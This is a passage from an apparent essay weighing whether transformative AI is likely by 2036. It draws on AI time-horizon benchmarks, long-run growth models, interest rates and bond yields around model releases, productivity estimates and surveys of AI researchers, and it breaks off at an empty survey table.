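Equal multiples of task length are not always equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, without assuming the shape of the relationship. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the past growth in horizons therefore came from a range where longer tasks were barely harder. Outside that range the relationship was close to METR's assumption, and since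 the leading models are now well past 30 minutes, the finding doesn't by itself imply a slowdown.

### Software tasks and other work

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unusually suited to AI. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can check most of the answers, so companies can train on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an important part of the range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Those tasks were mostly cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises of the kind OpenAI had said it was targeting.

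METR accepts much of this. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results of METR's new update, which included tasks that need judgment. AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

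Other tests on real work gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

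Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI. He also found that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks predicted.

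The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap. If a fifth of the tasks in a real job are impossible, badly described or dependent on information the AI doesn't have, no AI can reach 80% on them at any length. OpenAI's result for two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon not far below that range, which is many times longer than 12 minutes. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that 50% horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than METR's, and does not find that this gap is widening rapidly. On large software tasks that are easy to check, it finds horizons about 20 times longer than METR's.

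If the gap is a constant factor, it only causes a delay. If horizons on ordinary work were 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks but grew at the same rate, ordinary work would be 6.6 doublings behind. That is a little over two years at four months per doubling, or just under four years at seven. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. Naam's evidence of slower growth therefore matters more to a forecast for 2036 than the ratio of 33, but it covers only a few months at one company. It would take another year or two of such data to show whether AI is improving more slowly at judgment and messy work.

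### From a milestone to a transformed world

Even an AI that can do a month of research unaided is not yet transformative. Forecasters also have to estimate how likely it is to speed up progress and how likely faster progress is to change the world, because extrapolating a trend does not give either probability.

In a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that at some point before 2029 effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

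The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when supposing a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. The superforecasters based their low estimates on physical and technical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene.

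Eighteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and doubling energy use in a year is a stricter test than TAI. But the survey does show where forecasters disagree. Two forecasters can accept the same time-horizon trend, and even the same chance of automated research, and still put TAI above and below ten percent because they disagree about what happens after research is automated.

### Inputs that would give less than ten percent

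In the Direct Approach, slower growth in spending isn't enough to bring the probability below ten percent, as the superforecasters' inputs show. The computation requirement has to be higher too, and it is extremely sensitive to the least certain input, which is how much slower human judges are than an ideal judge. If they are only 5.3 times slower, instead of 53, the computation required for the worked example rises about three-million-fold, or 45,000-fold after Epoch AI's downward adjustment. Developers would then reach it around 2042 with the slow growth in effective compute that Cotra forecast, but around 2032 at the faster rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Epoch AI's own distribution gives a factor that low less than a one-in-ten chance, so a forecaster would need to be confident both that human judges are nearly ideal and that growth will slow sharply.

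The other way to get below ten percent is to doubt that enough computation will produce TAI in time. With the revised defaults, updated for the absence of TAI so far, the model gives a probability of roughly 55% by 2036, so the chance that affordable computation leads to TAI would have to be below about 18%. With the superforecasters' inputs, that chance would only have to be below two thirds.

Suppose someone thinks that a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability would be sufficient for TAI. To stay below ten percent, they would have to be at least 90% confident that the doubling time will average more than 22 months, over three times the slowest figure in METR's data. Staying below ten percent is much easier when starting from Naam's figure of 12 minutes for real work. Reaching one month would then take 9.7 doublings from September 2026, and a doubling time of about 13 months would delay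 that past 2036. A sceptic who trusts Naam's data and expects growth on real work to stay slow can therefore coherently assign a low probability.

A date that late is harder to get by extrapolating coding uplift. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the doubling time of uplift would have to rise from five months to 29 to delay the Automated Coder past 2036. If uplift started at 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the doubling time would still have to rise to 14 months.

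Someone who accepts the group's dates can still reach a figure below ten percent by rejecting the assumption that nobody slows AI down. With Halstead's minimum of 30% for TED-AI by January 2035, the chance that transformation follows by 2036, despite regulation and slow adoption, would have to be below one third. With the low end of the November forecasts, 35% before 2028, that chance would have to be below 29%, even though the world would have nine years to put TED-AI to use, so a delay of two or three years would not be enough. The forecaster would have to expect either a pause that lasts most of a decade or an economy that changes slowly even when AI can outperform its best experts.

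## Models of long-run economic growth

Many people who accept fast progress in AI still doubt that the economy could change as quickly. World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Explosive growth, at more than 30% a year, would double it in less than three years. If economists could rule out such growth for the next decade, that would be a strong reason to put the probability of transformative AI below ten percent, at least on definitions that depend on growth.

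Economic history doesn't obviously rule out transformative AI by the mid-2030s, because growth has sped up before. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses estimates in which world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. One more tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year. But the pattern is a poor guide to when that would happen. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so if the intervals had kept shrinking by the same factor, the third would have taken about 40 years and growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

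In an older forecast of this kind, published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month. They evidently chose the exact day as a joke, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

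### Roodman's model

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to economic output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Without its random part, his model is:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ

Y is the world's yearly output, s sets the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and δ is a small allowance for depreciation. The economy grows at a constant rate if B is zero, but if B is positive, it grows faster as it gets larger, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. All the doublings then fit into a finite period, so output reaches infinity on a definite date, roughly 1 ÷ (B × growth rate) away.

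Roodman added random shocks, so that history could have gone differently:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dW is a random shock at each instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. The shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. He chose this form partly for convenience, because it gives an exact formula for the probability that the economy reaches infinity by any given date.

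His preferred data series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Most of the early figures are inferred from population estimates, and he gave the oldest about a third as much weight as modern ones. Errors in the early figures seem to matter little, since scaling them down or up by as much as a factor of 2.7 moved the median date for infinite output only from 2047 to 2050 or 2043.

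In the preferred fit B is 0.55, so doubling output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The median date of 2047 has a standard error of eight years, and three other choices of data give medians of 2041, 2060 and 2073. The range of 2043 to 2065 in Karnofsky's table falls within that spread. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output, which is physically impossible.

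### The model's probability for 2036

In this model, the underlying growth rate, before each year's random shock, passes 30% about seven years before output becomes infinite, so the median date for passing 30% is around 2040. Roodman's fitted values give the following rough probabilities for the end of 2036.

| Starting point | Infinite output | Growth above 30% | Growth above 30%, allowing for error in the fit |
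|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2019 | just under 1% | about 27% | about a third |
| Output in 2026, if it grew 3% a year from 2019 | almost zero | about 3% | about 10% |

The last column treats the standard error of eight years as a 30% uncertainty in the waiting time. This is only an approximation, so the difference between a final figure of 9% and one of 11% means little.

Seven years of ordinary growth reduce the probability so much because the model already overestimated growth in 2019. At that year's output, it implies growth of about 7%, but actual growth was 2.9%. With B at 0.55, output would reach infinity in about 26 years if growth starts at 7.1%, and in about 63 years if it starts at 2.9%.

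How often the data are sampled matters even more. The preferred fit uses one observation per decade after 1950, because Roodman worried that yearly data would mix short-term ups and downs into the long-term trend and bias B downwards. With yearly data, the median moves to 2073, and the implied growth rate for 2019 is about 4.5%, which is closer to the actual rate. The chance of growth above 30% by 2036 is then well under 1%, even starting from 2019, although the same model fitted to the same history can also put it at a quarter.

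The record of Roodman's model is not encouraging either. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman got a median date of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data pushed it back 16 years, to 2047. He also fitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given year, and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the next two observations were also above the 90th. Every observation since 1990 was low relative to the predictions. The model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimated recent growth.

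Karnofsky quotes Roodman's advice to read the projection loosely, as making an upswing in the next century more plausible. That reading seems about right, but it is a much weaker claim than predicting a date in the 2040s, and weaker still than giving a probability for 2036.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

A curve fitted to output can't explain why the acceleration stopped, which makes it hard to say whether it will resume. Economists usually start from the fact that ideas can be shared. Two farmers can use the same plough design at once, even though each needs a separate plough.

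Roodman gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Because the economy now has four times as much to invest, each input rises by four units in the next generation instead of one, from two to six, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Growth accelerates because every input, including the number of people, expands with output.

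That last condition held for most of history. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. According to Davidson, this feedback loop ended around 1880, when richer societies began having fewer children. Capital and technology could still grow with output, but that alone could not keep growth accelerating. Output per person in the most advanced economies has since grown by about 2% a year, as a rising number of researchers has roughly offset how much harder new ideas have become to find.

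AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output if it can do the work of people, including research. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson also found that many growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Economists designed those models to explain steady modern growth, so the result is harder to dismiss as wishful curve-fitting.

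This argument gives a reason to expect much faster growth if AI becomes able to replace most human labour, but it is not evidence that such AI will arrive by any particular year.

### The case for two percent

The opposing forecast extrapolates from the last 150 years of growth instead of the last 10,000. Data for the shorter period are far better and more recent, and Davidson would give them more weight in forecasting the near future. His explanation of steady growth even suggests a slowdown, because if population growth falls, the number of researchers will rise more slowly, and without AI, output per person should grow more slowly too.

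Growth experts mostly agree with the forecast of steady growth. In a survey that Davidson reviewed, they expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and all of them were at least 90% confident that this rate would stay below 5%. Bell curves fitted to their answers give explosive growth a probability far below 1%, which, taken literally, would be one of the lowest forecasts in the debate.

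In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus compared an expert survey with a statistical model of past growth. Their results imply a greater than 35% chance that emissions concentrations will exceed those in the most severe climate scenario, so even conventional forecasts like these leave considerable uncertainty. The survey's extreme probabilities shouldn't be taken too literally. The survey didn't let experts describe outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, so those probabilities come from the shape of the fitted curve. It also didn't ask about explosive growth or advanced AI, and it showed the experts growth rates only from 1900 to 2000. They rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

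Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too. In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI reviewed the arguments and put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if AI can broadly replace human labour. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate is about whether such AI would cause explosive growth at all, and very little is about which decade, so it would be a mistake to spread the odds evenly over the rest of the century, which would give about 7% for the decade to 2036.

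### Bottlenecks

Many growth economists are most persuaded by the objection that output depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. If AI writes a drug company's research plans in an hour but a clinical trial still takes five years, the drug arrives only a little sooner.

A standard way to model this is to assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose that doubling the relative cost of a task reduces its relative use by only about 30%, and that AI does a share *a* of all tasks, measured by cost, in unlimited quantity. If the remaining tasks are done as before, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). Automating half of all tasks then at most doubles output, which over ten years is growth of about 7% a year. Automating 90% allows a tenfold rise, or 26% a year over the same period, which still isn't explosive.

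However, people whose jobs AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks. If they can move freely, the limit becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)².

| Share of tasks automated | Limit if workers stay put | Yearly growth over ten years | Limit if workers move | Yearly growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 7% | 4-fold | 15% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 26% | 100-fold | 58% |

Bottlenecks are a good argument against explosive growth if AI automates half the economy, but a much weaker one if it automates nearly all of it. They matter a great deal for growth by 2036, because even in optimistic forecasts, AI that can do most work arrives only a few years before then. In that time, workers would have to retrain and companies would have to build robots, power stations and factories.

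Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* weighs such limits against Davidson's expectation that human-level AI would put billions of virtual researchers to work on improving AI. These researchers could remove some bottlenecks themselves, for instance by designing better robots, but they would have more trouble with a shortage of land or a legal requirement for a person's signature.

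Another objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman's model includes a number for how much existing technology helps or hinders further progress, with negative values meaning that each advance makes the next one harder. American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3. In an illustrative economy where every other input grows with output, the value would have to fall below −9 to prevent runaway growth. Harder research alone therefore doesn't rule out such growth, provided that AI can make labour grow with output.

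Running down natural resources could end explosive growth. When Roodman added to his model a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, output surged and then collapsed to almost nothing. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people would presumably respond before the end, but it shows that an economy with explosive tendencies need not keep growing.

### Adding a date for AI

These growth models can produce a forecast for the 2030s only when combined with a date for the AI's arrival. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, generates that date by combining a compute model with a growth model. In the model, investment buys computing power, more effective compute automates a larger share of tasks, and the resulting output pays for further investment. Users can vary how much computation full automation requires and how easily one task substitutes for another, which lets them quantify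 the bottleneck argument.

GATE is useful for estimating how quickly growth would follow from a given amount of automation. But its dates depend heavily on the assumed computation requirement, an uncertain quantity that the forecasts based on brains and scaling laws also depend on. GATE's dates therefore add little independent support for the timing in those forecasts, and a sceptic who rejects the forecasts has no reason to accept GATE's dates.

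Growth models therefore don't set a minimum probability for TAI by 2036. Some versions of Roodman's model give a probability below ten percent, as does a literal reading of the expert survey, but neither is a credible forecast of TAI. Roodman's model contains no information about AI and already fits recent growth badly, and the survey had no question about TAI. The growth literature shows only that 150 years of steady growth are weak evidence against an economic explosion once machines can replace workers, because the theory that best explains the steady growth also predicts that it would end then.

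The models support a low probability if TAI is defined by growth, as in Cotra's report, because even after the software exists, growth depends on building factories and adopting the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI can replace most workers by 2033 and, if that happens, a 20% chance that annual growth passes 30% by the end of 2036. The probability of explosive growth by that date through this route is then 8%. Under Muehlhauser's reading, which requires only that the transformation be locked in by the stated year, the same forecaster's probability could be well above ten percent.

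## Interest rates and productivity data

Growth models don't predict when AI will be able to replace most workers. But investors who lend for 30 years must take some view of how rich the world will be when they are repaid, so bond prices may contain a forecast. Sceptics also point to productivity statistics, which should reflect whatever AI has added to output so far. Together, bond prices and productivity statistics make the strongest macroeconomic case for a low probability of transformative AI by the mid-2030s.

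### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone should raise the real interest rate on bonds, which is what lenders earn after inflation. People have less reason to save for 2050 if they expect to be far richer or dead by then. If enough people expect either outcome, savings become scarce and borrowers have to pay more for them.

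The usual formula, with the risk of death written separately, is:

r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, m is the yearly risk of extinction, and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption from year to year. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and m at 0, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%.

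Actual rates were far below that. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss after inflation. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues examined.

They also put AI forecasts into a fuller version of the formula, in which transformative AI brings either 30% growth or extinction. Cotra's 2022 forecast, which they read as a 45% chance by 2043, should have added about three percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 50% chance by 2032 should have added 6.5 points. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely. Anyone who thought it more likely could bet on rising rates or borrow while rates were still low.

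### How visible a ten percent chance would be

The argument is powerful against a 50% chance. We can test it against a 10% chance using a bond that makes a single payment at the end of 2056, 30 years from now. Without transformative AI, consumption would grow by 1.8% a year under Chow and colleagues' assumption. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate would then be 2.8%.

Now add a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% at the end of 2036 and stays there. After 20 years of such growth, people would be about 130 times richer than they would otherwise have been, and an extra dollar would matter about 130 times less to them. The bond's payment is nearly worthless in that case, so buyers will pay about 10% less for the bond today. Spread over 30 years, the lower price raises the yearly return by:

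(1 ÷ 0.9)^(1/30) − 1 = 0.35%

The full calculation gives 0.36 percentage points. Extinction has almost the same effect, because it makes the payment worthless. The choice of γ also makes little difference to the result, although it has a large effect on the rate without AI.

| Chance of 30% growth from the end of 2036 | Added to the 30-year real rate | Added to the rate for 2036–2056 alone |
|---|---|---|
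| 5% | 0.17 points | 0.26 points |
| 10% | 0.36 points | 0.54 points |
| 20% | 0.76 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |

An extra 0.36 percentage points would be very hard to spot. The US 30-year real interest rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. Ageing populations and slower population growth also affect rates.

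To get a probability from the interest rate, an analyst has to know what the rate would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose the actual rate is 1.6%. The example then implies a 3% chance of explosive growth from 2036 if the rate without AI would have been 1.5%, and an 11% chance if it would have been 1.2%. The simple formula can't be used to choose between these because the rate it predicts without AI, 2.8%, was already well above the actual rate at the end of 2022.

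The example understates the sceptic's case because it leaves out any chance of transformative AI after 2036. Anyone who gives it 10% by 2036 presumably gives it much more by 2050. If the yearly chance rises over time as Chow and colleagues assumed, a forecast of 10% by 2036 adds slightly under one percentage point to the 30-year rate, which is still only about half of its rise in 2022. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, but they can't show whether investors thought the chance was 5% or 15%.

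### Do rates follow expected growth?

The argument also requires interest rates to respond to growth expectations in practice. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, tests this using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields show the real rate directly, and professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries.

In the inflation-linked data, one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample based on ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the difference was about 0.2 points. Comparing changes over time instead of levels gave an average of about 0.5 points. If that relationship held up to 30% growth, the real rate would rise by about 15 points.

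Expected growth explained roughly a quarter of the variation in rates in the inflation-linked sample and only 1% in the larger one. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that many other factors affect interest rates. Their draft also left unfinished a causal test that would have used patent news as a source of changes in growth expectations. The evidence supports the direction of the effect, but all of it comes from economies growing at ordinary speeds.

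They found almost no direct evidence on the effects of a risk of death. Studies in Malawi show that people save and invest more when a new AIDS treatment, or better information, leads them to expect to live longer. Nobody has measured how a risk of human extinction affects interest rates.

The theory has exceptions too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing", and its effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI keeps producing desirable new goods, rich people may still have uses for extra money and so keep saving. People who care mainly about their position relative to others have no new reason to save less when everyone gets richer together. Uncertainty has the opposite effect from expected growth, because people who might end up either rich or unemployed have a reason to save more.

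### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi instead looked at how bond yields move when investors get news about AI. They examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields for up to 30 trading days before and after each release, since outsiders sometimes get early access. To check whether the movements could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis thousands of times with random dates from the same years.

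Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side, even after correcting for testing many bonds at once, but not over the longer window. Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when the forecast moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

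This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. In a standard model, it implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that chance adds up to 2.9 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about 26% over a decade. That is very hard to reconcile with the low real rates of 2022, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the model's assumptions implausible.

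Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the title's question with "No", based on an earlier version of this work that emphasised lower growth expectations. The 2026 version instead concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because releases of AI models move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. This conclusion is more cautious about what investors expect, but they could take the possibility seriously whether they thought its probability was 2% or 30%.

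The finding may also depend on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, analysed 47 releases, about half of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median release of a closed model and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all releases, the net effect was roughly zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Neither study can provide a probability for 2036, because there were so few releases and many were only weeks apart.

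### Why low rates might not mean a low probability

One reply to the interest-rate argument is that traders have little reason to correct rates that are too low. A trader who expects transformative AI can bet that rates will rise, but couldn't use the profit if everyone died and would hardly need it if everyone became rich. The trader benefits only if other people come to the same view early enough for the trader to enjoy the money. One commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues added that clients pay analysts to find shares that will go up, and that nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

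Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Rates could rise well before the AI arrives, and someone who thinks they are too low can borrow and spend now. But moving the world's interest rates would take a change in saving by millions of households, few of whom study AI forecasts. On this view, long-term interest rates reflect the expectations of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders. That seems a fair description of the extinction case, but it is less convincing for gradual progress, where investors would have years to profit.

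Another reply is that good news about AI could lower rates. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer, perhaps by losing their jobs, so they save more even though the economy grows faster. In a related model by Ricardo Caballero, AI enriches wealthy households, who save much of what they gain, which pushes rates down. PIMCO, a large bond investor, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower real rates over the medium term even if it raises growth later.

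The American government's finances provide another possible mechanism. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue rises with growth much faster than government spending does. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would make American government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, because the government could repay it more easily. Investors would then accept a lower yield, including on inflation-linked bonds, which the same government has to repay. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern around releases in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

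Companies that expect AI to be profitable borrow to build data centres, which should push interest rates up. This makes low rates more puzzling for anyone who thinks investors expect rapid growth. It also makes a future rise harder to interpret, because heavy borrowing for a technology that is profitable but not transformative would raise rates too.

Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues presented market efficiency as a reasonable starting assumption, and pointed out that correcting a three-percentage-point error in interest rates would be worth about $1 trillion in the American government bond market alone. Investors have much less incentive to correct an error of 0.36 points over 30 years, which ordinary rate movements could outweigh within months. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in Mercatus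 Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### AI share prices

Share prices suggest that investors are much more excited. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes the valuations of AI companies in July 2026 as extraordinary. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index had been outperforming the wider American market since 2015, and the gap had widened since 2023.

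Chow and colleagues gave four reasons not to infer AI timelines from share prices. Shares are worth nothing if AI kills everyone. Even if AI goes well, governments might seize the profits, or companies might have promised to give them away. The company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly traded. And faster growth raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today, so average share prices could fall.

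Another reason, Chen suggests, is that people may buy AI shares as insurance. Shares in AI companies are one of the few assets that will probably rise in value if AI takes your job. In Chen's model, a 1% yearly chance of a sudden leap in AI is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. That yearly chance compounds to 9.6% over ten years, just under the ten percent threshold.

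The closeness is a coincidence. The leap in the model cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter and raises total consumption by half, a rise far short of explosive growth. Different assumptions about how much people dislike risk would give a different probability for the same prices. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and Chen's preface identifies an error in one of its later results. Still, the model shows that share prices can be very high without investors considering transformative AI likely.

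Bond and share prices therefore don't provide a credible probability either above or below ten percent. They would be much more informative if long-term real rates rose by several points in many countries without an obvious cause such as inflation or government borrowing.

### Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity

The other part of the macroeconomic case starts from what AI does in the workplace. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The method is a standard result called Hulten's theorem:

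productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated the share of affected tasks from two earlier studies. One implied that AI could help with or take over about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, weighted by wages. The other, on computer vision, suggested that using AI would be worth the cost within ten years for about 23% of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.

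To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged experiments with writers and customer-service staff, in which AI tools cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The estimate is then 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu thought this was probably too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and his adjusted figure was about 0.53%.

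Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.66% over ten years, which is far too small for another industrial revolution. Readers can check each of his inputs, which they can't do with most sceptical forecasts. But his estimate is a single number with no probability attached, so someone who thinks it is the most likely outcome can still give transformative AI a 5% or a 20% chance.

Changing the inputs can raise the estimate a lot, but not to explosive growth. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the formula would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. That would roughly double the normal growth of output per person.

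The formula is also an approximation for small improvements, and it stops working for very large ones. If every task in the economy became 90% cheaper, the same resources would produce ten times as much, but the formula gives a gain of only 90%. It leaves out AI that speeds up research or creates new kinds of work. The low result therefore follows largely from assuming that AI will remain a modest tool for ten years. That assumption was easier to defend when the evidence came from early chatbots than it is now that AI agents can finish some software tasks that take people days.

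### Small effects so far

Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, which is too small to confirm or refute yet with productivity statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business fell by more than 1% in 2022 and rose by more than 2% in 2024, so ordinary swings are dozens of times larger than the effect he estimates. For the same reason, a good year for productivity is only weak evidence of an AI boom.

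Computers are the usual precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, so the lack of an early effect had been a poor guide to later growth. But the faster growth lasted only about ten years and was far from explosive, so sceptics have just as much reason to cite the example.

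How fast AI's effect on growth is increasing matters much more for 2036 than its current size. Suppose AI now adds 0.066 percentage points a year to growth. If that contribution doubled every year, it would pass 30 points in nine years. If it doubled every two years, it would be only about 2 points in 2036. Nobody can measure how fast the contribution is increasing while it is too small to distinguish from noise in the data.

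The rough update of Cotra's compute model gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By Bayes' rule, small effects in 2026 lower that to 10% only if they are 2.25 times as likely if transformative AI does not arrive by 2036 as if it does. If small effects are practically certain when it does not arrive, their probability when it does must be about 44% or less.

Whether AI's small effect on productivity so far should lower the probability of transformative AI by the mid-2030s depends on how it would arrive. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI automates its own research before it changes the wider economy, so small effects ten years earlier are expected and should barely change the probability. If AI instead has to spread through one industry after another, as electricity did, an economy heading for transformation by 2036 should probably show clear productivity gains by now. A forecaster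 who considers only that slower route plausible can reasonably use the lack of a visible productivity boom to go below ten percent.

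## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, respondents put the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by the end of 2036 at about 30% or about 9%, depending on which of two very similar questions they received.

### Three surveys and two questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two surveys. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. The 2023 survey went to authors from six conferences and journals, and respondents received $50 each.

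Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when full automation of labour (FAOL) would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, so respondents did not have to guess how quickly companies would adopt the machines.

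| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Every task: 10% and 50% dates | Every task by 2036 | Every occupation: 10% and 50% dates | Every occupation by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
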